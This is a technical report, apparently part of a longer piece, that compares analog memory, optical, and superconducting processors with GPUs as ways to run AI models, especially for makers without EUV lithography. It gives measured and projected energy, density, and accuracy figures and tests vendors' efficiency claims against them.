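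### IBM's phase-change chip

The best measurements on a real chip come from IBM. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) describes a 14 nm chip with 35 million cells, arranged in 34 grids of 512 by 2,048. Each cell contains a material that conducts well when crystalline and poorly when disordered. Electrical pulses set how much of the material is in each state, which determines the cell's conductance.

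IBM's chip keeps the input voltage constant and represents each input by the length of a pulse. Each column collects charge on a capacitor in proportion to conductance times voltage times duration. The chip then converts the capacitor's voltage into a pulse by comparing it with a steadily changing reference, and that pulse can go straight to another grid. Data need conversion only when they enter or leave the chip, so it avoids many of the usual ADCs.

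In a small test, the chip recognized 12 spoken keywords with 86.1% accuracy, against 86.75% for the same network in software. The larger test used five chips to run a speech-transcription network with 45 million weights from MLPerf, an industry benchmark. On the chips, the network got 9.26% of words wrong, against 7.45% in software, which exceeded IBM's own limit of 8.38% for calling the two equivalent.

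After a week without recalibration, drift had raised the error rate by only 0.4 percentage points. Programming errors were larger, with about 1% of the weights off by more than a fifth of the maximum weight. IBM stored the most sensitive layers twice, with opposite signs, to cancel fixed errors in the circuits. This doubled the number of cells those layers needed.

IBM ran the five chips one at a time, saving each chip's results for the whole dataset and then feeding them to the next. An ordinary computer did about 1% of the operations, including the small final layer, which was too sensitive to errors to run on the analog chips.

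The table gives the chip's efficiency in TOPS/W, or trillions of operations a second per watt. One TOPS/W equals 1 picojoule per operation.

| What the figure covers | TOPS/W | Energy per operation |
|---|---|---|
| One grid, at its peak | 20.0 | 0.05 pJ |
| The best of the five chips, measured | 12.4 | 0.08 pJ |
| All five chips on the speech network | 7.1 | 0.14 pJ |
| The same with estimated digital circuits | 6.7–6.9 | 0.15 pJ |

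The full system is only a third as efficient as the grid alone, mostly because it has to move and convert data and because some chips used only part of their cells. One of the five chips held only 1.8 million weights.

Ambrogio and colleagues calculate that the system would process 14 times as many speech samples per joule as the best MLPerf entry. Their estimate leaves out voltage regulators and some other parts, while the MLPerf figure covers the power of complete servers. The comparison also predates Blackwell, which uses 0.24 picojoules per operation in FP8 and 0.12 in FP4 at its peak. The analog chips used 0.15 picojoules, between Blackwell's two figures, to multiply 8-bit inputs by weights with an effective precision of about 4 bits. GPUs rarely reach their peak, so the analog system may still be well ahead in practice, but probably by much less than a factor of 14.

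Analog computing compares more favourably at the same node. An H100 circuit moved to 14 nm would use about 1 picojoule per FP8 operation, seven times IBM's estimate. Analog computing could therefore offset most of the energy disadvantage of 14 nm on work that tolerates low precision.

### Holding a trillion weights

The IBM chip can hold at most 17.8 million weights, with two cells for each. A trillion weights would need:

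10¹² ÷ 17.8 million ≈ 56,000 chips

At the density IBM achieved with the speech network, about 9 million weights a chip, a trillion weights would need 110,000 chips. The working circuits cover about 132 mm² on each chip, so 56,000 chips take about 105 wafers, ignoring waste at the edges. Groq's first chip, also on 14 nm, needs 30 wafers to hold a trillion 4-bit weights in SRAM. The IBM chip's memory cells are bulky, and they cover only about half of its working area.

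Flash memory, used in phones and storage drives, is much denser. In 2022, engineers at Mythic, another analog chip start-up, presented a 40 nm chip that stores weights in flash cells. IBM and the memory maker Micron have since used hybrid bonding to join a 14 nm logic die to a wafer of 3D NAND, the layered flash memory in modern storage drives. They tested 48 of its layers (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026, *3D-NAND-CIM*).

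| | IBM, 2023 | Mythic, 2022 | IBM and Micron, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Phase-change | Flash | 3D NAND flash |
| Logic process | 14 nm | 40 nm | 14 nm |
| Weights | 17.8 million | 80 million | 25 million |
| Working area | 132 mm² | 190 mm² | 5 mm² |
| TOPS/W, one grid | 20 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Logic wafers for a trillion weights | 105 | 34 | 3 |

Narayanan and colleagues compiled the Mythic figures from a paper by Mythic's own engineers. The IBM and Micron design would also need about three wafers of flash. Fabs can make both 3D NAND and 14 nm logic without EUV, and the design doesn't store weights in HBM.

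On the IBM and Micron chip, the flash cells in use cover about 0.25 mm², while the supporting circuits (converters, input circuits and control memory) cover 5 mm². Simpler versions of those circuits would raise the density further.

The density comes with less speed per weight, because only one of the 48 layers in each grid can work at a time. The chip does 0.58 trillion operations a second per mm², or about 41 PFLOP/s for a logic wafer, while a wafer of Blackwell dies reaches about 150 PFLOP/s in FP8. It uses 0.24 picojoules per operation, the same as Blackwell at its peak in FP8 and twice as much as Blackwell at its peak in FP4. The flash chip's weights have between 3 and 4 bits of precision, which is closer to FP4, and its energy figure leaves out the rest of the system. This design would therefore probably not save energy compared with the newest GPUs. Its advantage is that factories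 without EUV machines could use it to come close to those GPUs' energy efficiency.

The test network was a small image classifier with 11 million weights, and ordinary software did the steps between matrix multiplications. On a test with 10 categories, its accuracy was 96.0%, compared with 96.4% in software. With 100 categories, it was 76.6%, compared with 79.8% in software. The larger loss on the harder test suggests that the errors could matter more for demanding work. The largest network in these hardware tests, IBM's speech model, has about 1/22,000 as many weights as a trillion-weight model.

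Companies are starting with small models, which fit on one or a few chips. TetraMem, a Silicon Valley start-up, announced working samples of a 22 nm analog chip, made by TSMC, for wearables, audio processing and sensors, according to Evertiq's *TetraMem announces 22nm RRAM analog IMC SoC milestone* (2026).

### Attention

A language model also multiplies matrices that contain no fixed weights. The attention step compares each token with earlier ones, so both matrices come from the conversation itself. An analog chip would first have to write one of them into its cells, then keep adding to it as the conversation grew. Writing to phase-change and flash cells is slow, uses a lot of energy and wears the cells out. Ambrogio and colleagues therefore conclude that such chips must load all their weights before they start work and leave them in place.

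Chen and colleagues compute the attention products in digital circuits and keep only the fixed weights in analog. The table shows the effect on one layer of Llama 2 7B as it reads a 2,048-token prompt. The energy figures are based on their modelled efficiencies, assuming that attention uses the same energy in both designs.

| | Operations | All digital | Analog for fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
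| Fixed weights | 829 billion | 343 mJ | 49 mJ |
| Attention | 69 billion | 55 mJ | 55 mJ |
| Total | 898 billion | 398 mJ | 104 mJ |

The sevenfold energy saving on fixed weights falls to 3.8-fold overall because attention accounts for 8% of the operations but uses more than half of the remaining energy.

Longer prompts make this much worse. The work on fixed weights grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while the work on attention grows with the square of that number. With a 100,000-token prompt, attention would be two thirds to four fifths of all operations in this model. At the same energy per operation, the analog design would use only 10–20% less energy than the digital one. Newer models that skip many of the comparisons between tokens would keep more of the saving.

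The saving can also shrink when the model writes its answer. *IMC-CLINIC* (2026) explains that analog hardware helps most while the model reads the prompt, when arithmetic uses the most energy. During writing, fetching weights from external memory can use much of the energy unless many users share each fetch. Chips that keep all the weights in their own memory cells avoid these fetches, but they need enough cells for the whole model.

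A practical system would therefore probably split the work, as Nvidia does with Rubin and Groq 3. Narayanan and colleagues propose using analog flash for the large layers with fixed weights, which would leave DRAM free for the KV caches. A manufacturer limited to 14 nm could hold those weights on about a tenth as many logic wafers as Groq's first chip needs. It would still need HBM and digital processors for attention, and a lot of both for long conversations.

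### Training

These memories are poorly suited to training, which changes the weights at every step. A large training run can adjust each weight hundreds of thousands of times, while flash cells typically wear out after a few thousand to a hundred thousand rewrites. The adjustments are also too small for the cells to store. Each cell in the IBM and Micron chip has 16 levels, so neighbouring levels differ by more than 6% of the full range, and a typical training step changes a weight by far less than that.

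Training also has a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight and is more sensitive to noise. The survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) suggests using analog hardware mainly to run finished models, or for fine-tuning that changes few weights, and doing full training on conventional chips. Analog chips could still free GPUs for training by doing some of the work of running finished models.

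### Peking University's equation solver

A group at Peking University uses similar memory cells to solve matrix equations. In the four-cell example, this means finding the voltages that produce currents of 5 µA and 4.5 µA. Sun, Pedretti and colleagues (2019), in *Solving matrix equations in one step with cross-point resistive arrays*, showed that amplifiers connected in a feedback loop can do this. The amplifiers adjust the voltages until the currents match, and the circuit settles at 0.2 V and 0.1 V. A digital computer needs a number of operations that grows with the cube of the matrix size to solve the same equations.

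The analog answer is rough, with an error of nearly 20% in one test. Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips*, improve it in repeated cycles:

1. One chip solves the equation roughly, using only the most significant 3 bits of each number in the matrix.
2. A second chip multiplies the rough answer by the full matrix, and the difference from the target gives the remaining error.
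3. The first chip solves for a correction, which the system adds to the answer.

The multiplication in step 2 is accurate because the system splits each 24-bit number into eight 3-bit pieces and stores each piece in a separate cell, where the eight possible levels are easy to tell apart. But the precise multiplication requires many low-precision ones. Solving a 4 × 4 equation at 12 bits took 288 analog multiplications over three cycles.

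A foundry made both chips on a 40 nm process. The group solved a 4 × 4 matrix equation to 24-bit precision in nine cycles, and inverted a 16 × 16 matrix in ten by dividing it into 4 × 4 blocks. The rough solver, an 8 × 8 array on a circuit board, settled in about 120 nanoseconds, and a multiplication took about 60. A personal computer controlled the experiment. In a simulated radio network with 128 antennas and eight users, after three cycles the system recovered signals as accurately as a 32-bit digital processor.

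The widely reported claims of 1,000 times the throughput and 100 times the energy efficiency of digital processors are projections that assume circuits about six times faster than those the group measured and solver arrays much larger than any the group had built. At the measured speeds, the projected advantage for a 128 × 128 matrix falls to about 10 times the throughput and three to five times the energy efficiency.

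The throughput comparison is also with a single core of an H100, which has nearly 17,000 such cores. One core does at most about 4 billion 32-bit operations a second, so a thousandfold gain is about 4 trillion, against a peak of 67 trillion for the whole GPU. The result therefore does not mean that the chip would be 1,000 times as fast as an H100. The comparison still has some value, because the solver would be much smaller than an H100 and GPUs solve small equations well below their peak speed. The energy-efficiency comparison does not have this problem.

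The research has already led to a commercial prototype. In November 2026 the Chinese company Anatrix presented the AX100, which puts the solver on a single chip and can be made with mature processes, according to Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world's first fully integrated analog chip*. Anatrix says the chip solves an equation in under 100 nanoseconds, and *Китай представил чип, способный обойти GPU в сотни раз по эффективности* (2026) reports that it uses about 80 mW. The 2025 circuit took about 120 nanoseconds for a 4 × 4 matrix, so the AX100's speed is a large advance only if it handles bigger matrices or gives more precise answers. The Peking group says that a second chip, which performs a calculation used in recommendation systems, was 12 times as fast as advanced digital processors and more than 200 times as energy-efficient (VTC News' *Chip analog Trung Quốc xử lý nhanh gấp 12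 lần chip số*).

Anatrix also reports that its method cut the computation needed to update the weights of two AI models by 92% and 56%. Some training methods solve a matrix equation at each step to choose better adjustments, but large language models mostly train with simpler methods that don't. Even where the solver helps, it reduces only the computation for the update, not for the matrix multiplications before it. The solver could be useful for radio networks, robots and scientific computing, but running a language model involves almost no equations of this kind.

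## Optical processors

Optical processors do the same sums as analog memory chips but use light instead of electric currents. A beam's brightness represents an input, the fraction of light that a component lets through represents a weight, and a detector adds up the light that arrives. Light crosses a chip without charging a wire, and factories can make the optical parts on old processes without EUV.

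### Multiplying with light

Suppose two beams carry the inputs 0.8 and 0.4, as fractions of full brightness. Each passes through a modulator, which dims the light to a chosen fraction, the weight. If the weights are 0.5 and 0.25, the detector receives 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 and produces a proportional current. To multiply by a whole matrix, the chip splits every beam into *N* copies, one for each output, and gives each copy its own modulator. For negative weights, designers subtract one detector's current from another's, much as electronic analog chips do.

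This layout, called a crossbar, wastes most of the light. Splitting a beam *N* ways leaves 1/*N* of it on each path, and merging *N* paths into one cuts that by another factor of *N*. If *N* is 100, only a ten-thousandth of each beam's light reaches any one detector.

A mesh of interferometers loses less light when beams merge. An interferometer splits a beam between two waveguides (strips of silicon that guide light), delays the light in one of them, and joins the two again. All the light leaves through one output if the waves arrive in step, and through the other if they arrive half a wavelength apart. Delays in between divide the light between the outputs, so the delay sets the weight. But a beam may have to pass through *N* + 1 interferometers, and each absorbs about 5% of the light, which leaves 3% after 65 interferometers and 0.1% after 129.

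A third design gives each input its own wavelength and uses tiny rings of waveguide, each tuned to pick out one wavelength, as the weights. The wavelengths must be far enough apart that a ring treats its own signal evenly and ignores its neighbours:

bandwidth needed ≈ 10 × *N* × inputs per second

At a billion inputs a second, 100 wavelengths need 1 terahertz of bandwidth, about the range of a typical silicon ring. At 10 billion inputs a second, they would need 10 terahertz, but the band that optical components normally use is only 4 terahertz wide.

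Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing*, simulated all three designs with the electronics each one needs. The table gives the upper limits they found.

| Design | Main limit | Largest matrix | TOPS/W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossbar | Light lost in splitting and merging | 100 × 100 | 0.4 |
| Interferometer mesh | Light lost in each interferometer | 800 × 800 | 10 |
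| Rings | Number of wavelengths | 100 × 100 | 15 |

The estimate for the 800 × 800 mesh must be based on losses far below 5%. IBM has already built an electronic analog chip, Hermes, that reaches 9.8 TOPS/W, so even these upper limits are not much better than electronic analog computing.

Real meshes are much smaller. *Large-scale photonic interferometric complex-valued processors capable of wavelength division multiplexing*, by Kita, Ikeda and colleagues, describes a 16 × 16 mesh that recognised handwritten digits with 79% accuracy, using no electronic weights. An earlier 10 × 10 system reached 97%, but 8,372 of its 8,552 adjustable parameters were electronic. Kita and colleagues set the delays with small heaters, which also warm the neighbouring interferometers. In their simulations, this stray heat made the matrix less accurate as the mesh grew.

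### What stays electronic

Light passes through a chip in well under a nanosecond, and the chip can't store it, so weights and KV caches stay in SRAM or DRAM. Reading them takes an optical processor as much energy as it takes any other processor.

A neural network also applies a nonlinear step after most matrix multiplications, such as setting negative numbers to zero. Beams of light don't interact in ordinary materials, so it is hard to use one signal to switch another. Mars, an earlier prototype that the American company Lightmatter (2020) presented at a chip conference, therefore sent its results to a 14 nm electronic chip for these steps.

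Data must pass through converters each time it moves between the two kinds of hardware. As in electronic analog chips, a larger matrix allows more multiplications per converter. Mars, which multiplied by a 64 × 64 matrix, used 64 converters at the input and 64 at the output for 4,096 multiplications.

Attention is difficult for optical processors too, because its matrices change constantly and heaters and phase-change materials are too slow to keep up. *General-Purpose Photonic Computing Primitive for Contemporary Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes a unit that applies one factor of a multiplication to each end of a modulator, so the optics need not store either. The start-up Opticore sends in the weights, as well as the inputs, as light. Hamerly's *Large-Scale Photonic Homodyne Tensor Processor* describes the company's 256 × 256 array, which computes at up to 7-bit precision and 20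 billion samples a second. At full size and speed it would do about 2.6 PFLOP/s, as much as a Blackwell B200 does in FP16.

However, the Opticore array would take in 512 new numbers every 50 picoseconds. At one byte each, that is about 10 terabytes a second, the bandwidth of four HBM4 stacks. Faster multiplication would therefore worsen the memory shortage unless nearby SRAM could supply the same numbers repeatedly.

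### Large parts on old processes

These chips use infrared light with a wavelength of about 1,550 nm, which shrinks to about 450 nm inside silicon. A waveguide much narrower than that can't confine the light, and one that bends too sharply leaks it. The tightest practical bends have a radius of about 3 micrometres, and each interferometer in Kita and colleagues' mesh has arms about 828 micrometres long.

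Finer lithography would not shrink optical components, so optical chips gain little from new nodes. Mars used a 90 nm process for its optics. GlobalFoundries sells a 45 nm process that puts optics and electronics on one die, but TechInsights' *GF Fotonix Unites CMOS, Photonics* describes the process as unsuitable for large digital designs. Chips made with it also need a separate laser, because nobody has a commercially viable silicon laser.

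The patterns still have to be accurate. The two arms of an interferometer in Kita and colleagues' chip differed by only about 50 nm on average, or 0.006% of their length, but even so they had to calibrate every interferometer.

The table compares silicon area per weight. The NorthPole figure is the area of the whole die divided by the number of 4-bit weights its cores can hold, so it includes the area used for arithmetic. The Lightmatter figures are the areas of the optical dies divided by the number of weights in their matrices.

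| | Area per weight |
|---|---|
| IBM's NorthPole (12 nm, electronic) | 2 µm² |
| Optical weight assumed by Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues | 500–4,000 µm² |
| Lightmatter's 2025 processor | 21,000 µm² |
| Lightmatter's Mars (2020) | 37,000 µm² |

At 900 µm² each, a typical value in the simulations, a trillion optical weights would fill nearly 13,000 wafers, compared with 30 for Groq's first chip. An optical processor for large models therefore has to load weights from electronic memory a piece at a time, which loses the main advantage of computing inside memory. Speed makes up for some of the size, since one optical weight can process up to 10 billion inputs a second.

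### Where the energy goes

Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues also collected typical power figures for each part, which are enough to estimate when an optical multiplication saves energy. The estimate here is for a bank of rings whose weights take no power to hold, with 8-bit converters and enough light to match the accuracy of a digital chip with 4-bit weights. Matching that accuracy requires a detector signal about 50 times as strong as the noise. Lasers mounted on silicon turn only about 9% of their electricity into light.

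| | 100 × 100 matrix, 1 billion inputs a second | 40 × 40 matrix, 10 billion inputs a second |
|---|---|---|
| Lasers | 1.1 W | 1.1 W |
| Input converters, which drive the modulators | 0.4 W | 1.6 W |
| Amplifiers for the detectors | 3.0 W | 1.2 W |
| Output converters | 0.4 W | 5.1 W |
| Total | 4.9 W | 9.0 W |
| Operations a second | 20 trillion | 32 trillion |
| Energy per operation | 0.24 pJ | 0.28 pJ |

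The detectors themselves use almost nothing, but the amplifiers that make their tiny currents readable take most of the power at the lower speed. At the higher speed, the output converters do. For the lower speed, the energy per operation in picojoules is roughly:

18.8/*N* + 0.55/√*N*

The electronics use 18.8/*N* pJ per operation and the lasers use 0.55/√*N*, where *N* is the width of the matrix. A Blackwell GPU at its peak uses 0.24 pJ per operation in FP8, which the optical step matches when the matrix is about 100 wide. Matching Blackwell's 0.12 pJ in FP4, which is closer to the precision of the optical weights, takes a matrix about 225 wide. Running the optical step ten times as fast lowers these widths to about 48 and 100, but the optical band then has room for only about 40 wavelengths, so the rings fall just short of the width needed to match even FP8.

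Weights that need constant power to hold them use much more energy per operation. A ring heater draws about 2 mW while it holds a weight. At a billion inputs a second, each weight performs 2 billion operations a second, so the heater adds about 1 pJ to each operation, regardless of matrix size. The heaters in some interferometer designs draw 25 mW, which adds 12.5 pJ at the same rate.

The comparison favors the optical design because the optical figure excludes memory, control circuits and the light that the modulators absorb, while the Blackwell figure covers the whole chip.

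### Lightmatter's processor

The most complete optical processor so far is the one Lightmatter described in *Nature* in April 2025. It has four optical dies, each with a 128 × 128 grid, and two electronic control dies made on a 12 nm process. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* gives totals of 50 billion transistors and a million optical components. It reports 65.5 trillion operations a second using 78 W of electrical power and 1.6 W of light. It does not state the process node of the optical dies.

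Kita and colleagues point out that light in this processor only carries the inputs and copies them across the grid, while electronic circuits apply the weights and add the results. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues describe it the same way, although the review *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025) describes the grids as interferometer meshes.

Lightmatter's processor uses a format the company calls 16-bit adaptive block floating point, in which each block of numbers shares one scale factor set by its largest number. The processor converts the rest to simple fixed-point values before the analog step and amplifies the analog result before converting it back to digital. The sum of 128 products typically fills only about a tenth of its possible range, so eightfold amplification recovers about three bits of detail but cuts off the few largest results.

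The processor ran unmodified versions of ResNet, a small version of the language model BERT, and a program that plays Atari games. According to heise online's *First light processors operate AI efficiently*, it reached 90% of a conventional processor's accuracy at classifying images, but just under 30% at answering questions in natural language. Lightmatter's description of its accuracy as "approaching" that of 32-bit digital systems is therefore true only for some tasks.

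The table compares the processor with Nvidia's V100, a 12 nm GPU from 2017, and the B200. The processor's power figure includes the 1.6 W of light.

| | Operations a second | Power | TOPS/W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter, block 16-bit | 65.5 trillion | 79.6 W | 0.8 |
| V100, FP16 | 125 trillion | 300 W | 0.4 |
| B200, FP16 | 2,500 trillion | 1,200 W | 2.1 |
| B200, FP8 | 5,000 trillion | 1,200 W | 4.2 |

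The optical processor is about twice as efficient as the GPU on the same node, but it does half as much arithmetic with more than twice as many transistors. Blackwell is 2.5 times as efficient as the optical processor in FP16 and five times as efficient in FP8, which is probably the fairer comparison given the optical processor's test results.

The speed equals 4 × 128 × 128 billion, so Lightmatter may have counted a multiplication and an addition as one operation. GPU makers count them as two, which would raise the efficiency to 1.6 TOPS/W. However, producing 1.6 W of light takes roughly 5 to 18 W of electricity, and if the 78 W leaves this out, the original figure falls to 0.7 or 0.8 TOPS/W.

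heise online also quotes Mario Chemnitz, a photonics researcher at the University of Jena, who calculates that the processor is three times as fast as an A100 and ten times as energy-efficient. The A100 does 312 trillion FP16 operations a second, nearly five times as many as the optical chip. His ratios do fit the A100's 32-bit speed of 19.5 trillion operations at 250 W, so he probably compared a 16-bit analog format with FP32. Chemnitz also says that Lightmatter has disclosed too little for a conclusive assessment.

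Silicon area is a bigger problem than energy. Each optical die measures 14 by 25 mm (Dumé, 2025, *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*). A wafer holds about 165 of them, enough for 41 processors, which together do 2.7 PFLOP/s. A wafer of Blackwell dies does 75 PFLOP/s in BF16, and a wafer of Huawei's 7 nm Ascend dies does 31. Matching a single B200 would take almost a whole wafer of optical dies, plus 76 control dies.

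Lightmatter's team says the design could grow to 512 × 512 units on one die, which would let each conversion serve four times as many multiplications. At the present unit size, that die would cover about 5,600 mm². Lithography limits a die to 858 mm², so each unit's area would have to become about 6.5 times smaller.

### Microsoft's analog optical computer

Microsoft tried to avoid most of the conversions. In September 2025, Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues (2025), in *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*, described a machine that keeps a signal circulating between optics and analog electronics:

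1. Sixteen tiny light-emitting diodes (microLEDs) shine with brightness set by the current state.
2. Lenses spread the light over a liquid-crystal panel, like those in projectors, whose pixels hold 256 weights.
3. Sixteen detectors add up the light from the panel's columns.
4. Analog circuits apply the nonlinear step and drive the microLEDs again.

One cycle takes about 20 nanoseconds. The machine repeats it until the signal settles, and only then converts the answer to digital form. Each cycle pulls the signal back towards the same final state, which helps to correct analog noise.

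The machine can run only networks designed to settle in this way. Kalinin and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and simple curves, with weights of 9-bit precision. For the digits and clothing, 99.8% of its answers matched those of a digital simulation of the same hardware. However, a digital layer with 12,544 weights, about 49 times as many as the optical part, first compressed each 784-pixel image into 16 numbers. The machine also handled models with 4,096 optical weights by running 16 small networks one after another. The networks needed only about 180 nanoseconds to settle, but the machine measured the signal for 6.4 microseconds to average out noise.

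The widely quoted efficiency of 500 TOPS/W is a projection for a machine that nobody has built. It would hold 100 million weights in 25 modules and do 400 PFLOP/s on 800 W. At 20 nanoseconds a cycle, the existing machine does about 26 billion operations a second, so the projection is about 16 million times as fast. It depends on several improvements:

- The light sources and circuits must run at 2 GHz, whereas the microLEDs in the experiment manage 200 MHz.
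- Each weight must fit on one pixel of the liquid-crystal panel, whereas it now occupies 120.
- One module must handle both positive and negative weights, or the number of modules doubles.

None of these looks physically impossible, and industry already makes the components in volume. Kalinin and colleagues compare their efficiency figure with 4.5 TOPS/W for the best GPUs at 8 bits, so the design could be ten times less efficient than its target and still use much less energy per operation. But they expect it to hold at most 2 billion weights, and a trillion weights would take 250,000 modules.

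### Taichi's 160 TOPS/W

Tsinghua University reports that its optical chiplet Taichi, published in *Science* in April 2024, reaches 160 TOPS/W. Taichi combines interferometers with diffraction, in which light spreads out and overlaps as it passes through a patterned surface. Diffraction can mix very many signals at once with almost no energy. Taichi divides a task among many shallow optical networks instead of using one deep network, so errors have less chance to build up. It sorted handwritten characters into 1,623 categories with 92% accuracy, and the group also used it to generate images.

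The figure of 160 TOPS/W is equivalent to 0.006 pJ per operation, about 40 times less than Blackwell uses in FP8. With the converters and amplifiers in the energy estimate above, a matrix would have to be between 1,600 and 3,000 wide for the electronics alone to use that little energy per operation. The figure must therefore either count operations from very large optical transformations or leave out much of the electronics. Either way, it is a poor guide to the energy needed to run a language model, whose weights operators need to choose freely and replace when the model changes.

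Comparisons across the field have similar problems. The review *What is next for LLMs?* concludes that the most advanced optical systems already beat electronic ones by orders of magnitude in energy efficiency and computing density. But it puts Nvidia's GPUs at only 0.63 TOPS/W, about a seventh of Blackwell's FP8 figure, and it takes the optical figures from separate papers on particular chips.

Optical processors have a clear lead in delay. Lightelligence's 64 × 64 optical chip, PACE, solves a type of optimisation problem in five nanoseconds, which Dumé reports is 500 times as fast as the best GPU systems. That speed could matter in trading or control systems. Saving nanoseconds on a multiplication hardly helps a language model, which takes milliseconds to produce each token, mostly for other reasons.

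### Optical links

Optical communication is much closer to wide use in AI than optical computing. Huawei already sells clusters with thousands of optical transceivers. The August 2026 review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* lists optical tensor processors as research and Lightmatter's optical interconnect, Passage, as an early product. Microsoft also still presents its optical computer as research.

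Lightmatter has changed direction. When it introduced its *Nature* result, it said that the problem to solve "today" is connecting millions of chips, and that it is fully committed to that. Its M1000, a layer of optical wiring that sits underneath processor dies, has a total bandwidth of 114 terabits (about 14 terabytes) a second, compared with 10 terabytes a second between the two halves of a Blackwell GPU. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* reports that the company showed four racks of production hardware in late 2025.

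Light is easier to use for data links than for computation. A link's detector usually has to distinguish only a few brightness levels, often just bright and dark, while an optical processor's detector has to resolve a sum finely enough for an 8-bit converter. A link also needs no memory or nonlinear steps. It competes with short-range copper, whereas an optical processor competes with digital arithmetic that already uses a fraction of a picojoule per operation.

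Optical links also avoid the area problem, because each modulator carries billions of bits a second and a chip needs far fewer modulators than weights. The small rings that Lightmatter uses as modulators drift off their wavelength as they warm up. Lightmatter (2025) corrects this with a feedback circuit that keeps the rings working from 0 to 105 °C, and it puts the lasers in a separate unit that feeds up to 16 wavelengths into each fibre. For a manufacturer without EUV, such links could reduce the time that older chips spend waiting for data from one another, though transistors would still do the arithmetic.

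## Superconducting and thermodynamic processors

Superconducting and thermodynamic processors are even further from practical use than optical processors. Superconducting processors replace transistors with switches that use almost no energy but work only near absolute zero. Thermodynamic processors use ordinary transistors, but run them at such low power that electrical noise randomly flips their output, and compute with the random results. Backers of both say older lithography is good enough to make them.

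### Josephson junctions and the cost of cooling

A superconductor loses all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. A Josephson junction consists of two pieces of superconductor with a very thin barrier between them. Current crosses the barrier without any voltage until it reaches a limit, the critical current. Beyond that limit, the junction emits a short voltage pulse and resets. Every pulse has the same size, about 1 millivolt lasting 2 picoseconds, and a circuit can treat a pulse as a 1 and its absence as a 0. The energy of each switch is roughly:

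critical current × pulse size = 0.1 mA × 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ V·s ≈ 0.2 attojoules

An attojoule is a millionth of a picojoule. Pulses also travel along superconducting wires with almost no loss.

These circuits run at about 4 kelvin, the temperature of liquid helium, and a refrigerator has to remove all the heat they produce. Even a perfect refrigerator would need (300 − 4) ÷ 4 = 74 W to move one watt from 4 K to a room at 300 K. Large helium plants need roughly 250 to 300 W for each watt removed, and small coolers that remove only a watt or two need several thousand. Superconducting computers therefore make sense only at large scale. The research institute imec compared the electricity costs of ordinary and superconducting AI systems, and according to All About Industries, the superconducting system became more efficient between ten and some hundreds of PFLOP/s. Ten PFLOP/s is the FP16 speed of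 about ten H100s.

If cooling takes 300 W of electricity for each watt of heat removed, each switch uses about 60 attojoules of electricity. The table shows how many switches a superconducting processor's energy budget allows for each FP16 operation, including that operation's share of memory access and control.

| Target | Energy per operation | Switches allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Match an H100 chip | 0.7 pJ | 11,000 |
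| Match a Blackwell B200 | 0.48 pJ | 8,000 |
| 25 times better than a B200 | 0.019 pJ | 300 |
| 100 times better than an H100 | 0.007 pJ | 110 |

A 16-bit multiplier contains thousands of junctions, though only some switch in each cycle. Beating today's GPUs looks feasible on these numbers, but a hundredfold gain would need much smaller critical currents or very efficient circuits.

### imec's design and Snowcap

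Anna and Quentin Herr, then scientific directors at imec, described a superconducting AI computer in *How to Put a Data Center in a Shoebox* (2024). It would have about 1,000 stacked chips and perform 20 exaflops (2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second), with a hundred times the energy efficiency of the best chips of the time, according to TechRadar. If that speed is for 16-bit numbers, it matches the speed of 20,000 H100s. Those would draw 34 MW with cooling and networking, so a computer a hundred times as efficient would draw about 340 kW. TechRadar also calls the design 20 times as fast as the leading supercomputer, but supercomputer rankings use 64-bit arithmetic, so that comparison probably overstates its advantage.

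The design is meant for standard manufacturing tools and 300 mm wafers, with niobium titanium nitride as the superconductor. imec has built the basic parts and tested them at low temperature. EEJournal reports wires as narrow as 50 nm that stay superconducting up to 13 K, and junctions that carry more than 2.5 mA per square micrometre. At that current density, a 0.1 mA junction is about 200 nm across. If the gaps are as wide as the wires, the pitch is 100 nm, which a DUV machine can print in a single exposure. The claim that these chips need no EUV is therefore credible.

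The Herrs have since co-founded Snowcap Compute, an American start-up that raised $23 million in June 2025. Snowcap claims about 25 times the performance per watt of the best chips after cooling, according to The Star's *Snowcap Compute raises $23 million for superconducting AI chips* (2025). That is far less than TechRadar's hundredfold or the "up to 200 times" that imec advertises. The baselines differ, and ordinary chips have improved since the earlier claims, but the lower figure is easier to believe. Snowcap says existing fabs can make its processors (SiliconANGLE, 2025). It planned a first, basic chip by the end of 2026 and full systems later, but does not appear to have announced a working chip.

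IBM and the big Japanese computer makers tried to build superconducting computers in the 1970s. The junctions were slow to reset, which limited the clock speed. IBM gave up in the mid-1980s, while ordinary transistors were improving rapidly. Newer superconducting circuits avoid the slow reset, but they still have to outperform GPUs that improve every year.

### Density, memory and links

Josephson junctions take up much more space than transistors. *Scaling NbTiN-based ac-powered Josephson digital to 400M devices/cm²* (2023) sets out a path to 4 million devices per square millimetre, compared with 15 million transistors at 28 nm and 91 million at 7 nm. Anna Herr says imec's technology already exceeds the earlier superconducting record 500-fold (eeNews Europe's *Superconducting CMOS gives AI chip power boost*). A superconducting chip might run at 30 GHz, about 15 times as fast as a GPU, which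 would make up for much of the gap. If its circuits needed as many junctions as ordinary ones need transistors, each square millimetre could do roughly two thirds as much work as 7 nm silicon.

Many junction circuits store bits as currents circulating in small loops of wire that are hard to shrink. *Inductorless Fast Phase Logic* (2026) describes a design without these loops that could raise density a hundredfold, but it is still a proposal.

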